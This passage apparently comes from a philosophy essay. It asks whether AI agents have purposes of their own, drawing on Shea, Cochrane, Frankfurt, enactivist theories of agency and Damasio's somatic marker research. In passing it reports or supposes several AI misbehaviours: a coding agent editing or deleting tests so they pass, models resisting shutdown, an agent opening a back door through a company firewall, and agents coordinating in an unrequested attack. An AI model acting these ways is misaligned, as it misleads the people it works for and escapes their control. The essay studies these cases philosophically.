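Reinforcement learning makes it harder to deny that a model can have purposes of its own, because the results of earlier attempts shape its later behaviour, much as they do when the jay learns where to search. One possible reply is that a purpose acquired in training isn't the model's own because the company decides what counts as success. If the company rewarded the model for breaking tests, the same procedure would produce a model that breaks them. A dog trainer also decides what to reward, but biscuits work only because the dog already wants them, whereas a model need not want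 anything for a reward to change it. This reply seems right about current methods, but on this view, whether a purpose is the model's own depends on who controls the feedback, and people could gradually hand that control to the model.

Shea says that a model pursuing goals its developers never intended is no exception, because the natural way of acquiring purposes is still missing. If a guided missile locks on to a ferry instead of a warship, it still corrects for the wind and turns when the ferry turns. We would not conclude that it had acquired a purpose of its own, because it is only applying the steering its makers gave it to the wrong target. A misaligned model is far more flexible than a missile, but AI agents already pursue their assigned goals flexibly. If Shea is right that this is not enough to make those goals their own, then flexibility in pursuing an unassigned goal is not enough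 either.

Matthew Egbert, a computer scientist who models living systems, makes a similar distinction. In the University of Auckland's *Could AI develop goals of its own?* (2026), he says that even the simplest bacteria act on their own behalf, while current AI systems solve problems that humans set. He leaves open whether an artificial system could act on its own behalf, and he has joined a three-year, $7 million research programme that will investigate the question.

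Shea concedes that people who appeal to biology can seem parochial, as if they were favouring their own kind, but he replies that his account of where a system's own purposes come from is not "organocentric". If what matters is how purposes and behaviour arise together, a system need not consist of cells. He thinks that only living things have purposes of their own for now, but that AI systems could begin to develop them and that there are already "tiny hints" of this.

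On the reading illustrated by the jay, such hints would come from an AI system whose successes helped to keep it going, by a standard that nobody else set. Resistance to shutdown might seem to qualify, but Facal records that participants at the IVADO symposium disagreed. Some suggested that it could indicate an emerging form of agency, and others answered that behaviour alone does not justify attributing desires to a machine. On Shea's view, it would also matter how the resistance arose. A model that resists shutdown because its training text contains many characters who do so has not acquired that purpose in the way the jay acquired its own.

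Shea adds that if this is a path, people can choose not to take it. They could build more and more powerful tools while living things remained the only source of purposes.

### Cochrane: goals and caring

The philosopher Tom Cochrane draws a more drastic conclusion from the same premise about AI goals. In *Do AI agents have minds?* (Information Age, 2026), he argues that a system without goals of its own has no mental states, conscious or unconscious. He starts from Franz Brentano's view that every mental state is about something. Cochrane says that perceiving and thinking are things we do, because in both we try to pick out some part of the world. Even seeing is a task as soon as we use the light on our retinas to orient ourselves. Since a task needs a goal, he concludes that a being can have a mind only if it has goals.

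However, some mental states do not seem to involve trying to do anything. When a woman hears a door slam, she may turn to see what happened. Turning serves a goal, but it is hard to say what she was trying to do in hearing the slam. If some mental states simply happen to people, a system without goals could still have those states. Cochrane's argument about goals does not depend on his conclusion about minds, so it can stand even if that conclusion is too strong.

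According to Cochrane, a thermostat regulates the temperature, but it does not have the goal of regulating it. A book contains words that refer to things, but the book isn't trying to refer to anything. People have those goals and use these devices to achieve them. Before we attribute agency to a program, he says, we have to be convinced that its goals don't depend on a human having them.

AI agents do invent sub-goals, sometimes surprising ones. The coding agent decided for itself to search the files and later to make the date order depend on the user's country. Cochrane argues that such sub-goals mean nothing apart from the aims of the people who program and instruct the agent. He compares them to a football player's sub-goal of running past a defender, which means nothing unless she is trying to score. Scoring, in turn, is only making a ball cross a line unless she is playing football.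 Without the larger goal, he says, whatever she does on the field is "merely activity".

The claim that a sub-goal would "mean nothing" without the user's request could be that it would have no content or that it would have no point. The coding agent's sub-goal of finding the file that reads dates has a definite content, since we can say exactly what would count as success without mentioning the developer. But the search has no point without her request. That is enough for Cochrane's purposes, though it is a weaker claim than it first appears, because the agent may still represent its sub-goal and act on it in the way that Davidson's theory requires.

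Sub-goals can also persist after the goals they served are gone. The psychologist Gordon Allport called this the functional autonomy of motives. His examples included a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for it after he has retired and no longer needs the income. Similarly, a model that often earns reward in training by gathering information first might come to gather information even when it serves no further goal.

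Cochrane's answer to the sailor example is that the man has come to care about the sea. On his account, genuine agents have goals in order to promote things they care about. For example, a hungry person goes to a bakery and buys a sandwich, and the trip has a point because she wants to stop being hungry. He thinks AI agents are unlikely to care about anything independently, because caring grew out of the processes by which living bodies keep themselves alive.

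*Desire homuncularism*, a talk on Dennett's late work, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Dennett's intentional stance attributes desires to a system solely on the basis of whether doing so predicts its behaviour, but late in his career he suggested that a real mind must consist of parts that themselves have simpler forms of caring. The talk compares a corporation with a volunteer club. A stereotypical corporation still aims at profit after replacing an employee, but a club's goals shift as members join or leave because those goals come from what the members want. Someone could also make the corporation appear to reach its goal by altering the numbers in a spreadsheet, but would have to fool each club member separately to fake the club's success.

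On this view, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, has a rich model of the game but does not care about winning. Language models may be in the same position. The requirement concerns how a system works, so a machine that nobody would call alive could in principle meet it.

The point about faking success applies to the coding agent, which can delete the tests if its only goal is that they pass. But people who care about many things also cheat on tests, so an agent's readiness to take this shortcut shows that its goal is narrow, not that it cares about nothing. The club example also doesn't prove that a system can care only if its parts do. At some level, the caring parts must be too simple to have caring parts of their own, and whatever explains how they come to care might also explain how a whole system could.

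### A jay, a soldier and a coding agent

Three cases help separate the source of a goal from whether it matters to the agent. Suppose the jay is digging for an acorn in January, a soldier is holding a bridge until dawn because his commander ordered him to, and the coding agent is working on the dates, and any of them may fail.

The jay's goal of finding acorns comes from its hunger. It did not choose to be hungry, but no one else gave it the goal. If it fails, it gets colder and weaker and may learn to search somewhere else, and if it keeps failing it dies.

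The soldier's goal comes from his commander, who may not have told him why the bridge matters. If he fails, he may be killed, his friends may be killed, and he may face a court martial and years of shame. The army deliberately attached some of these consequences to the order. But threatening him with prison works only if he already wants to be free, and appealing to his loyalty works only if he is loyal. The order motivates him through purposes he had before he received it. He could also refuse and accept the punishment, and then he would not have adopted the commander's goal at all.

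The coding agent's goal comes from the developer. If the agent fails, she still has a broken program. The harness stops calling the model, and the next user gets the same model in the same condition. The company may eventually retrain or withdraw the model because of many such failures. This is a loss to the model, comparable to punishment or death, only if the model has some interest in staying as it is, which is what the comparison is supposed to show. Telling the agent that it will be shut down if the test fails might change its behaviour, but that would resemble the threat of a court martial only if the agent cared about continuing to run.

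So a goal can come from outside and matter a great deal to the agent, as the soldier's does. The coding agent, by contrast, itself came up with the idea of using the user's country, but nothing suggests that it has anything to lose if the idea is bad.

What happens to an agent when it fails is only a rough test of whether its goals are its own. A dying woman may change her will to leave her money to a school she has never visited. If her solicitor loses the document, she will never know and nothing bad will happen to her, but the goal is still her own because she cares about the school. Cochrane is therefore right to emphasise caring, although it is harder to check for than a loss. Someone who thinks caring is just a stable readiness to pursue something and give up other things for it can look for it in a model, but someone who thinks it has to be felt will not be satisfied by anything found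 there.

### Evolution, upbringing and breeding

People did not invent their most basic goals either. Facal reports that, at the IVADO symposium, Jeff Sebo cautioned against applying stricter standards to AI than to humans, who are still shaped by biology, socialisation and other outside influences. Chai and Railton (*Agency in Humans and AI*, 2026) observe that people acquire most of their knowledge, skills and goals by learning from others. If the coding agent's goals are not its own because they came from outside, then most human goals would seem not to be our own either.

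Defenders of the argument can rightly reply that natural selection has no purposes, so it cannot impose them on anyone. Animals also don't work for it in any ordinary sense. As *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) explains, evolved agents have an immense variety of inner standards that stand in for fitness, rather than pursuing it as a single goal. These standards keep one another in check, so a hungry jay may leave an acorn alone when it sees a hawk. A couple who use contraception are working against the fitness that explains their desire for sex, but nobody thinks they are failing someone they work for. A developer, by contrast, does have a purpose, and the coding agent serves it.

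The same answer does not work for upbringing, because parents do have purposes. Suppose a farmer raises his daughter to take over the farm. He praises her when she helps with the lambs and sighs when she talks about moving to the city. At thirty she wants to run the farm more than anything else. Her father deliberately gave her this goal because he had a use for it, but few people would say that this alone means the goal isn't hers.

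Breeding is an even closer parallel to training. For generations, shepherds bred from the dogs that herded sheep best, so a border collie has its urge to herd because people wanted it to. But when there are no sheep, a collie may try to herd children or bicycles, and it can become restless and unhappy with nothing to do. The urge belongs to the dog, whatever the shepherds wanted it for. This is a serious problem for any version of the argument that rests only on where a goal came from.

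A defender can reply that the shepherds worked with an animal that already wanted things. They redirected its interest in chasing prey, just as the farmer relied on his daughter's affection for him. Training a language model starts from a network of random numbers, which presumably wants nothing. The reply is plausible, but a defender who makes it gives up the original premise. The objection is now that the coding agent has no wants besides its goal, rather than that the goal came from someone else.

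### Goals that nobody chose

A more direct problem with the premise that an AI agent's purposes come from its makers and users is that some apparently don't. In *Goals Without Authors*, the AI safety organisation LawZero uses the term "implicit agency" for models' tendency to act as though they had goals of their own. It gives the example of an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba. Researchers there reported in December 2025 that the agent had connected to an outside address, in effect opening a back door in the company's firewall.

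An AI agent can acquire a goal that its developers did not choose, because they reward behaviour instead of writing a goal into the model, and more than one goal can produce the behaviour they reward. Suppose a company trains a coding agent by giving it a point whenever all the tests pass. An agent that aims to repair faults will earn points, and so will an agent that aims to make tests pass. As long as the tests are good, the company cannot tell from the score which agent it has made. The difference appears when the agent meets a fault it can't repair and a test it can edit. If it edits the test, it is pursuing a goal that the company did not choose and would have rejected.

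Cochrane's statement that humans set the goals that ultimately drive AI agents is therefore too simple. It fits the developer's request but poorly describes the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, since nobody had asked for anything like it. Cochrane could reply that those agents were still trying to pass an exercise that people had set. That may be true, but a model whose training had left it with an unintended final goal would not ultimately be driven by a goal that humans had set.

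A goal that nobody gave an agent may still not be the agent's own. After a brain injury, a man may feel compelled to count every stair he climbs. Nobody gave him this goal, but he may experience it as an intrusion and want to be rid of it. An unintended goal in a model could likewise be a by-product of training that matters to nobody, including the model. So Shea can accept that models pursue misaligned goals without conceding that they have purposes of their own.

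### Making a goal one's own

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt proposed that whether a goal from outside becomes the agent's own depends on what the agent wants to want. Two addicts may crave the same drug equally strongly, but one hates the craving and the other is glad of it. For Frankfurt, the willing addict has made the desire his own in a way the unwilling one has not, however the craving began. The farmer's daughter could do the same with her ambition if she asked herself at thirty whether she wanted to go on wanting the farm, and found that she did.

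A language model can produce an endorsement of whatever goal it has, but this is weak evidence that the goal is its own. If the developer asks for the day first, the model will produce reasons for that order, and if she then asks for the month first, it will produce reasons for that too. It has the goal of fixing the dates only while the prompt is present. The general disposition to help is a better candidate for a goal of the model's own, because training produced it and it persists from one user to the next. This disposition also leads the agent to act on the developer's request, much as loyalty leads the soldier to carry out the commander's order.

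There is little evidence that models care about such things. In Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, the models' rankings of outcomes had no detectable effect on how well they worked, though the experiment did not test helpfulness itself.

Chai and Railton distinguish AI agents from animals and people by what they can do with their goals. AI agents can form sub-goals and plans, but people "for now" mostly specify their end goals. For example, a passenger in a driverless taxi names the destination and leaves the rest to the car. Animals and people also revise their end goals. Chai and Railton suggest they do so because an agent with only fixed responses adapts badly when the situation changes, even though such responses take less thought and work well in familiar situations.

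Becoming more skilled does not give a program the ability to choose its own goals. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and its developers found that it played better as they removed human input. It found moves that no one had taught it, but it could not decide to prefer a draw to a win.

Chai and Railton do not think that an agent must be able to revise its end goals. They think agency consists of several capacities that come in degrees, including representing the environment, planning, and learning from results. They see little reason to deny that a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks for dust has some claim to be an agent, as long as we remember how limited it is. On their view, the first premise is false as a general claim about agency, and having its own end goals is one way a system can be more or less of an agent.

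The soldier's case partly supports them. He may hold the bridge all night without knowing what it is for, and he is certainly acting, so an agent need not share the final purpose of what it does. But he acts because he is loyal, or afraid of prison, or unwilling to desert his friends, and those purposes are his. A more defensible premise would require only that an agent have some purpose of its own that leads it to take on the purposes of others. The coding agent's trained disposition to help would have to serve as that purpose, and whether it can depends on whether helping matters to the agent at all.

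## Must an agent have a living body?

Enactivists, a school of philosophers and cognitive scientists, argue that things matter only to a being that has to keep itself going, as living bodies do. A bacterium falls apart without food, so food matters to it. The model behind the coding agent stays the same whether or not the agent fixes the dates, so on this view helping doesn't matter to the agent.

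This is one version of the claim that an agent needs a body, and people often run it together with three others.

### Four claims about bodies

The weakest claim is that an agent must be a physical thing. The coding agent runs on chips, uses electricity and changes what is on a disk, so it qualifies. The claim rules out only abstract things, such as the list of numbers that defines a model when no computer is running it.

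Miller (2025), in *An Eye for an 'I'*, a master's thesis in logic at the University of Amsterdam, argues for the more demanding claim that agency requires a sense of embodiment, because agents must be able to sense and manipulate the world they inhabit. She still thinks that some AI models are low-level agents, since a system can be an agent over a limited world such as a simple game. One of her examples is a program that had learned to play Breakout, in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball at targets. When researchers moved the paddle up the screen, the program struggled, while people adapted quickly. Miller suggests that people use the same hands and eyes for every task, whereas for the program the change was like having to control its hand from a metre away. If she is right, a body helps an agent carry its skills from one task to another, but this doesn't show that a body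 is necessary for acting at all.

Miller's reason for requiring a "sense of embodiment" doesn't support the idea that an agent must be aware of its body as its own, though the phrase also suggests this. An ant needs senses and legs to find a crumb and carry it home, but presumably it doesn't need to think of itself as having them.

Finally, enactivists claim that an agent needs a body that keeps itself alive. This is different from needing a body that senses and moves. A warehouse robot senses and moves but does not keep itself alive, while a lichen keeps itself alive but hardly moves. An argument for one requirement is therefore not an argument for the other.

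### The enactive view

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the term "enactive" in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They rejected the idea that the brain receives information, builds an internal model of the world and then sends out commands. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) explains the alternative, that perceiving is a skilled activity. When people move their eyes to the left, the scene shifts to the right. When they turn their heads, the sound at each ear changes in a way that reveals where it comes from. On this view, perceiving means having mastered such regularities by moving about.

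The biological part of the view is older. In the early 1970s Varela and Humberto Maturana coined the word "autopoiesis" for the process by which a living system continually produces its own parts and boundary. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes how this works in a cell. Metabolism makes proteins and fats. The proteins must fold into the right shape to work, and they do so only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. The cell controls that composition by moving substances across its membrane, and the membrane and its transporters are made of those same fats and proteins. If any of these processes stops, the others soon stop too.

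Enactivists derive norms from this cycle. Whatever an observer thinks, sugar is good for the cell because it keeps the cycle going, and poison is bad for it because it breaks the cycle. Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that self-production alone accounts only for the difference between survival and death. To distinguish better from worse, a cell must also detect that things are going badly and respond before the cycle breaks down, an ability he called adaptivity.

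The fact that something will stop does not obviously mean that it ought to continue. A candle flame keeps itself going too, because its heat turns wax into vapour, which burns and produces more heat. Yet few people would say that wax is good for the flame or that the flame has failed when it goes out. Enactivists can reply that a flame does nothing about a shortage of wax. That is a good reason to exclude flames, but it relies more on the ability to respond to a threat than on the risk of dying. A machine might be able to respond in the right way without being able to die.

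### Three conditions for agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) gives the most exact version of the enactive view. It starts from the idea, common to existing definitions, that an agent does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. It then derives three conditions for agency from this idea.

- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them, whereas a cell makes its own boundary.
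- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the active source of what passes between it and its environment.
- Normativity: the system regulates this activity according to norms that it generates itself.

Each condition excludes cases that the others might allow. Gas in a container is not an individual, because the container holds it together. A kitten warmed by its mother is an individual, and the warmth meets one of its own norms, but the mother is the one acting. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, but no norm of theirs governs it.

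Asymmetry is surprisingly hard to define. An agent does not have to supply the energy, since a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and is still acting. Nor can an observer simply measure which side has more influence at each moment. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it are equally at the mercy of gravity on the way down. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define asymmetry by an agent's ability to change the terms of the interaction. If *S* is the state of the agent, *E* the state of the environment and *Q* the conditions under which they affect each other, then

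d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*; *Q*)

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), for some interval of time, where *p* is part of *Q*

The first two equations are symmetrical, as each side affects the other. The third is not, because the agent's own state changes some of the conditions. The diver starts on solid ground and uses a few muscle movements to enter free fall, after which gravity causes the descent, whereas the faller's muscles did not start the fall.

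Under the full definition, an agent is a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The network needs certain things from its environment, and it changes how it interacts with the environment in ways that help keep some of its own processes going.

### A bacterium and a thermostat

The standard example is a bacterium such as *E. coli* swimming up a sugar gradient. It swims in fairly straight runs, tumbling between them and setting off in a random new direction. Receptors on its surface compare the present concentration of sugar with the concentration a few seconds earlier. If the level is rising, the bacterium delays its next tumble. Runs toward the sugar therefore last longer than runs away from it, and on average the bacterium climbs the gradient. Barandiaran and colleagues note that the only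 information it has is an intensity that varies with the rotation of its flagella.

The bacterium meets the individuality condition because its metabolism produces its membrane and its other parts. It meets the normativity condition because sugar keeps that metabolism going. It has interactional asymmetry because it changes what it encounters next by altering the rotation of its flagella.

However, the biochemist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* swims toward some substances it cannot use as food and ignores some that it can. Its steering responds to its receptors and not directly to the state of its metabolism, so the steering resembles a thermostat inside a living cell. The example in *Defining Agency* is a bacterium whose steering does depend on its metabolism, and the paper leaves open what to say about reflexes that work independently of the rest of the organism. Frankfurt's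 example of the pupil of the eye raises a similar difficulty, because a part of the body adjusts the pupil, not the person. An enactivist could reply that the steering still serves the bacterium's norms because it usually leads the bacterium to food. But that is partly because of past natural selection, not the bacterium's present efforts to maintain itself.

An actual thermostat does much worse. It was assembled in a factory, and its parts would last just as well apart, so it lacks individuality. It does have a little asymmetry, since it switches the heating on and then senses the result. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which scores systems on a longer list of features, gives it partial credit for this feedback but still denies that it is an agent. The norm of 20 degrees is the householder's, and nothing need happen to the thermostat if the room freezes. *A "good regulator theorem"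 for embodied agents* (2025) distinguishes this extrinsic regulation, in which a device controls the temperature of a room, from intrinsic regulation, in which an organism controls its own temperature.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, warn against letting an observer count anything as an agent by picking out a state it tends to return to, because the concept would then no longer distinguish norms a system generates from functions people give it. They also think enactivists have explained why agency is more than manipulating symbols but have not always said what internal organisation it requires. They add anticipation, proposing that a system becomes an agent when it regulates its interactions with its environment in light of possible futures.

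### A library that talks

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) applied the three conditions to language models and concluded that the models fail two and partly fail the other.

On individuality, they argue that people build and maintain a model, and that the model's own activity neither produces it nor directly affects it. They also find it hard to say whether the candidate agent is the text, the model or the hardware. Unlike a bacterium, which makes its own boundary, a model does nothing that determines where it ends.

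On normativity, they say that a model is never at risk and that its standard of success is a mathematical function that engineers apply during training. As evidence, they note that a model can often identify an error in its own answer when asked to look, but otherwise carries on past it. This evidence is weaker now, because the coding agent dropped its first edit as a result of running the tests itself, without any comment from the developer. An enactivist can reply that the developer's tests supplied the standard, so the agent noticed a failure by her norms and not by its own.

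Barandiaran and Almendros are more generous about asymmetry. They compare a bare model's response to a prompt to rolling down a slope. But each piece of text the model produces becomes part of its next input, and with memory, planning and tools, it can partly escape the slope by "rewriting the landscape" it rolls through. They liken such a system to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and runs his life from notes and photographs.

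Barandiaran and Almendros classify a language model as an automaton rather than an agent. They reserve the word "action" for what agents do, call what machines do "operations", and use "task" for something either can carry out, such as writing a summary. A language model performs tasks in language, and they also call it a "library-that-talks". The text used to train GPT-3 was equivalent to about two million books, and in conversation a model applies this material to whatever the user wants. Its output has the structure of purposeful writing because people with purposes wrote the books, and further training keeps it within limits that people find acceptable.

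The comparison to a talking library explains well how a system could write with apparent purpose and have none. It fits the coding agent less well. Such a library could tell the developer how other people have fixed date errors, but it would not open her files, try a repair and revise it when a test failed.

### Agents that work for hours

In 2024 Barandiaran and Almendros could still say that errors accumulate without supervision. They imagined an agent that bakes a cake with 98 per cent accuracy but puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. They thought it was too early to judge whether such systems could even operate as if they were agents. Models now work for hours with tools, which makes the case for asymmetry much stronger.

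After a single request, an agent may issue hundreds of commands, each of which determines what it reads next. It can also change the conditions of its own work, as the third equation requires. For example, it may install a program that lets it open a new kind of file, or write notes to guide itself once its earlier text is no longer available to it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident went further and set up their own message board, and it would be strange to say that the environment did this to them.

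Clémence Bergerot's view that reinforcement learning captures a rudimentary form of agency supports the same conclusion and, according to Facal, relies on nearly the same three criteria. She also discussed "empowerment", a measure of how much control an agent can exert over its environment, but noted that this measure strengthens the case for environmental influence by shifting attention from goals to control. An agent could have very high empowerment even if nothing mattered to it.

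Barandiaran had not changed his verdict when he spoke at the same symposium in May 2026. Facal reports that he described genuine agents as entities for which certain outcomes matter and which actively maintain themselves through interaction with their environment. He said that language models lack this kind of organisation, and suggested that current AI may be "intelligence without agency". These reasons concern individuality and normativity, so an AI system's ability to work independently for long hours does not answer them. *Defining Agency* also treats individuality as a precondition for asymmetry and normativity. If the model, the harness and the record do not form an individual, there is strictly speaking nothing that can have the asymmetry.

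Some researchers are trying to give AI agents the individuality they lack. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a software agent on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. The agent gets a lasting identity from a cryptographic key and acts by sending transactions. The framework behind this work treats asymmetry as comparatively easy to achieve in this way. It leaves open whether the need to pay fees to persist could become the agent's own norm or would remain a rule its designers imposed.

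### Jaeger: algorithms as mimics

Johannes Jaeger, a biologist who works on the philosophy of living systems, reaches a much harsher conclusion. He thinks algorithms can only mimic agency and that people should stop using the term "AI agent". His first reason is that organisms, unlike algorithms, make themselves. An organism has to spend energy to persist, whereas a program works just as well after being stored, erased and reloaded any number of times.

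His second reason is that computers separate software from hardware. A company could stop the coding agent halfway through its task and resume it on different chips. Nothing like this is possible in a cell, because its genes specify the enzymes that read and copy genes, as if the tape in a tape recorder also produced the recorder. For the same reason, Jaeger thinks putting an algorithm in a robot would not help. The robot's sensors and motors, and the rules for using them, come from its makers, whereas a cell builds its own.

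Jaeger's third reason uses a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a "small world", such as chess, every problem has a definite starting point, target and set of moves. Organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce or misleading and they must first work out what the problem is. Jaeger argues that algorithms exist only in small worlds and cannot deal with ambiguity.

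This third argument now looks weak. The coding agent's whole task was to deal with an ambiguous date, and it succeeded. Even Barandiaran and Almendros, who agree with Jaeger that models are not agents, count explaining jokes among the things models can do. Jaeger could reply that the ambiguity was a problem only for the developer and that nothing is relevant to the agent itself. That may be true, but it depends on his first argument, that only a system that makes itself has anything at stake.

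Mimicking something sometimes amounts to doing it. A simulated calculator really adds, though a simulated storm makes nobody wet. Jaeger thinks agency is like the storm. He accepts that programs can imitate self-production, but he argues that the imitation would always be incomplete, partly on the basis of mathematical work by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen that other theorists dispute. A simulated bacterium eats no sugar, but the coding agent's edit really changes the developer's file. If the edit only mimics action, it must differ from real action in what produced the change, and calling it mimicry doesn't explain that difference.

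### Does the material matter?

Functionalists hold that mental capacities depend on how a system is organised and not on what it consists of. Barandiaran and Almendros reject this view but illustrate it fairly. Someone reads that it will rain, knows that umbrellas keep people dry and takes one. On this view, the inference makes the behaviour intelligent, and a language model can make the same inference. The model has never seen rain, but the person has not seen today's rain either. Barandiaran and Almendros object that a system's output is not automatically an action, just as being blown against a bicycle is different from reaching for it. Functionalists can agree, and would say that the reaching is an action because a goal and a belief produced it, which is roughly Davidson's answer.

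Functionalists and enactivists disagree less than it may seem about what an agent must be made of. *Defining Agency* states that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and its definition does not require an agent's processes to be chemical. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, also notes that the three conditions do not mention being alive. The dispute is therefore mostly about how an agent must be organised. Functionalists require internal states that represent the world and lead to suitable behaviour, while enactivists require processes that sustain each other and would otherwise stop.

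Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, propose a different kind of organisation and deliberately require neither life nor consciousness. On their account, an agent's actions depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, its repertoire of possible behaviour, and its surroundings, and these actions then change all three. A cat that has learned that it enjoys pushing glasses off tables is an agent. A single-celled organism is not, because its reactions depend on the kind of organism it is and not on what it has individually learned, whereas enactivists treat the bacterium as the clearest case of simple agency. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents, but that adding memory and tools might produce an agent.

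Enactivists also have to explain people who act against their own survival. A hunger striker is plainly acting, yet she is doing the opposite of what her metabolism needs. Enactivists answer that habits and ways of life can also sustain themselves, and can generate norms in doing so. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a mesh of habits that sustains itself through the person's actions. A philosopher works hard to write a good paper because being a philosopher is part of what he is trying to preserve. This explains the hunger striker well, since she is protecting a commitment that makes her who she is.

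If a network of habits can be an individual with norms, a network of patterns in a computer might be one too, which makes the case against software harder to state. A chatbot's manner in a long conversation partly sustains itself, because each polite reply makes the next more likely. The best enactive reply is that this pattern persists without any activity to maintain it. The text of a conversation can sit on a disk for ten years and the conversation can then resume unchanged, whereas a person who stops practising the piano gets worse at it. This reply is plausible for current systems, but the fragility it requires depends on how a system is organised, not on whether it is made of living tissue.

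### Software worlds and robots

Miller's requirement that an agent sense and manipulate its world is easier for software to meet. The coding agent senses its world by opening files and running tests, and manipulates it by editing. Rafiee and Sutton repeat the comparison that a system that has only watched traffic lights may predict green, yellow and red perfectly but has nothing to fall back on when the light breaks, while an enactive system can intervene and explore. By this standard the coding agent does well inside its small world of files, since it found out what was wrong by changing something and looking at the result.

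Rafiee and Sutton separate this ability from the question of whether the criteria of success come from the agent itself. Suppose, for example, that a company puts the coding agent's model in charge of a machine with cameras and arms and asks it to clear a table. The machine has a physical body, it senses and moves, and engineers could give it a detailed model of its own limbs. It now meets the first two claims about bodies and, on some readings, the claim about awareness as well. But the clean table still matters only to the people who want it clean. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) classifies artificial systems the same way, crediting conversational agents that have bodies with embodiment but not with precariousness, the condition of having one's continuation at stake.

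So the normativity objection applies equally to the robot, and critics of AI agency who point out only that chatbots lack bodies are relying on the wrong claim. Enactivists want a machine that depends on its own success. Engineers have begun to experiment with artificial forms of homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a living body within the range it can survive.

### From consciousness to agency

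In *The Mythology of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. This is the best-known recent argument for tying minds to living bodies. Because a system could lack all experience and still act, Seth's conclusion about consciousness does not rule out AI agency, although people sometimes cite him against it.

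One could extend Seth's argument to agency by adding the premise that only conscious beings act. If Seth is right, this would exclude AI agents, but it would also exclude bacteria, unless they are conscious too. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have even basic agency, largely on enactive grounds. But since a bacterium pursues goals without conscious awareness, they leave open that a future machine might do so too.

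The premise is more plausible if it concerns only a richer kind of agency. Perhaps nothing can care about an outcome, or have a reason to prefer one life to another, unless it can feel. Antonio Damasio's work on the body's part in feeling and choice is relevant here. A defender of this view would have to show that intentions or reflection require experience, not just that they occur with it in humans.

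The alternative is to argue directly that agency requires metabolism, whether or not metabolism also produces consciousness. This is the enactive argument again, and it would not need Seth's conclusion. It would also have to require more than the definition in *Defining Agency*, which allows for agents without metabolism.

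## What did Damasio find about emotion and decision-making?

The neurologist Antonio Damasio has argued for more than thirty years that people make poor decisions about their own lives when they lack emotional signals from the body. He uses "emotion" to mean a set of bodily changes, such as a faster heartbeat and sweating palms, and "feeling" to mean the experience of the body's state, so a person can have an emotion without feeling it. His evidence comes from people with brain injuries, so even if he is right about people, it may not follow that a machine without emotions cannot really choose anything.

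### Patients who knew better

One patient, known by the initials EVR, had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues report in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994) that he got a perfect score on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out a rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. His memory was good and he was not impulsive. When researchers described social problems and ethical dilemmas to him, his solutions were about as good as anyone else's. Yet in his own life he often decided against his interests and did not learn from the results.

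*The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes the same pattern in other patients. Before their injuries they might have been intelligent, creative and successful. Afterwards they had trouble planning a day's work, chose unsuitable friends and partners, and lost money and social standing. They performed normally on standard tests of intelligence, language, attention and memory.

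The patients also showed little emotion in situations that would once have moved them. Damasio's group tested this by measuring skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly and so gives a rough measure of bodily arousal. Patients with ventromedial damage responded normally to a loud noise or a deep breath, so their sweat glands and the nerves controlling them worked. The researchers then showed participants neutral pictures, such as landscapes, and disturbing ones, such as mutilated bodies. Healthy people and patients with damage outside the frontal lobes reacted to the disturbing pictures, but the ventromedial patients did not.

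Damasio reasoned that the loss of emotion probably contributed to the patients' bad decisions, since he could find no other defect that would explain them. But the injury could instead have damaged two unrelated abilities that depend on neighbouring tissue. To make his case, he needed to explain how emotion could affect a decision and find a way to measure the patients' decisions in a laboratory.

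### The somatic marker hypothesis

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. A somatic marker is a bodily signal, learned from past outcomes, that steers a person toward or away from an option. Suppose a woman lends money to a charming acquaintance who never pays it back.

1. The outcome is bad. She loses the money and has a painful quarrel.
2. Her body responds. Her stomach tightens and her heart races.
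3. Her brain stores an association. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex records a link between this kind of situation and this kind of bodily state. Other parts of the brain store the facts, and the bodily state needs no storage because the brain can produce it again.
4. A signal comes at the next choice. Two years later another charming acquaintance asks for a loan. As she imagines agreeing, the link brings back something of the earlier bodily state, which marks the imagined outcome as bad.

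The signal in the last step can take two routes. In the first, which Damasio calls the "body loop", the ventromedial cortex acts on the body through structures such as the amygdala. The woman's stomach tightens, and nerves report the change to the brain areas that map the body. In the second, the "as if body loop", the signal goes straight to those areas, which take on the pattern they would have if her stomach had tightened. Damasio thinks that the body loop came first, in evolution and in each person's development, but that people may now use the as-if loop more often.

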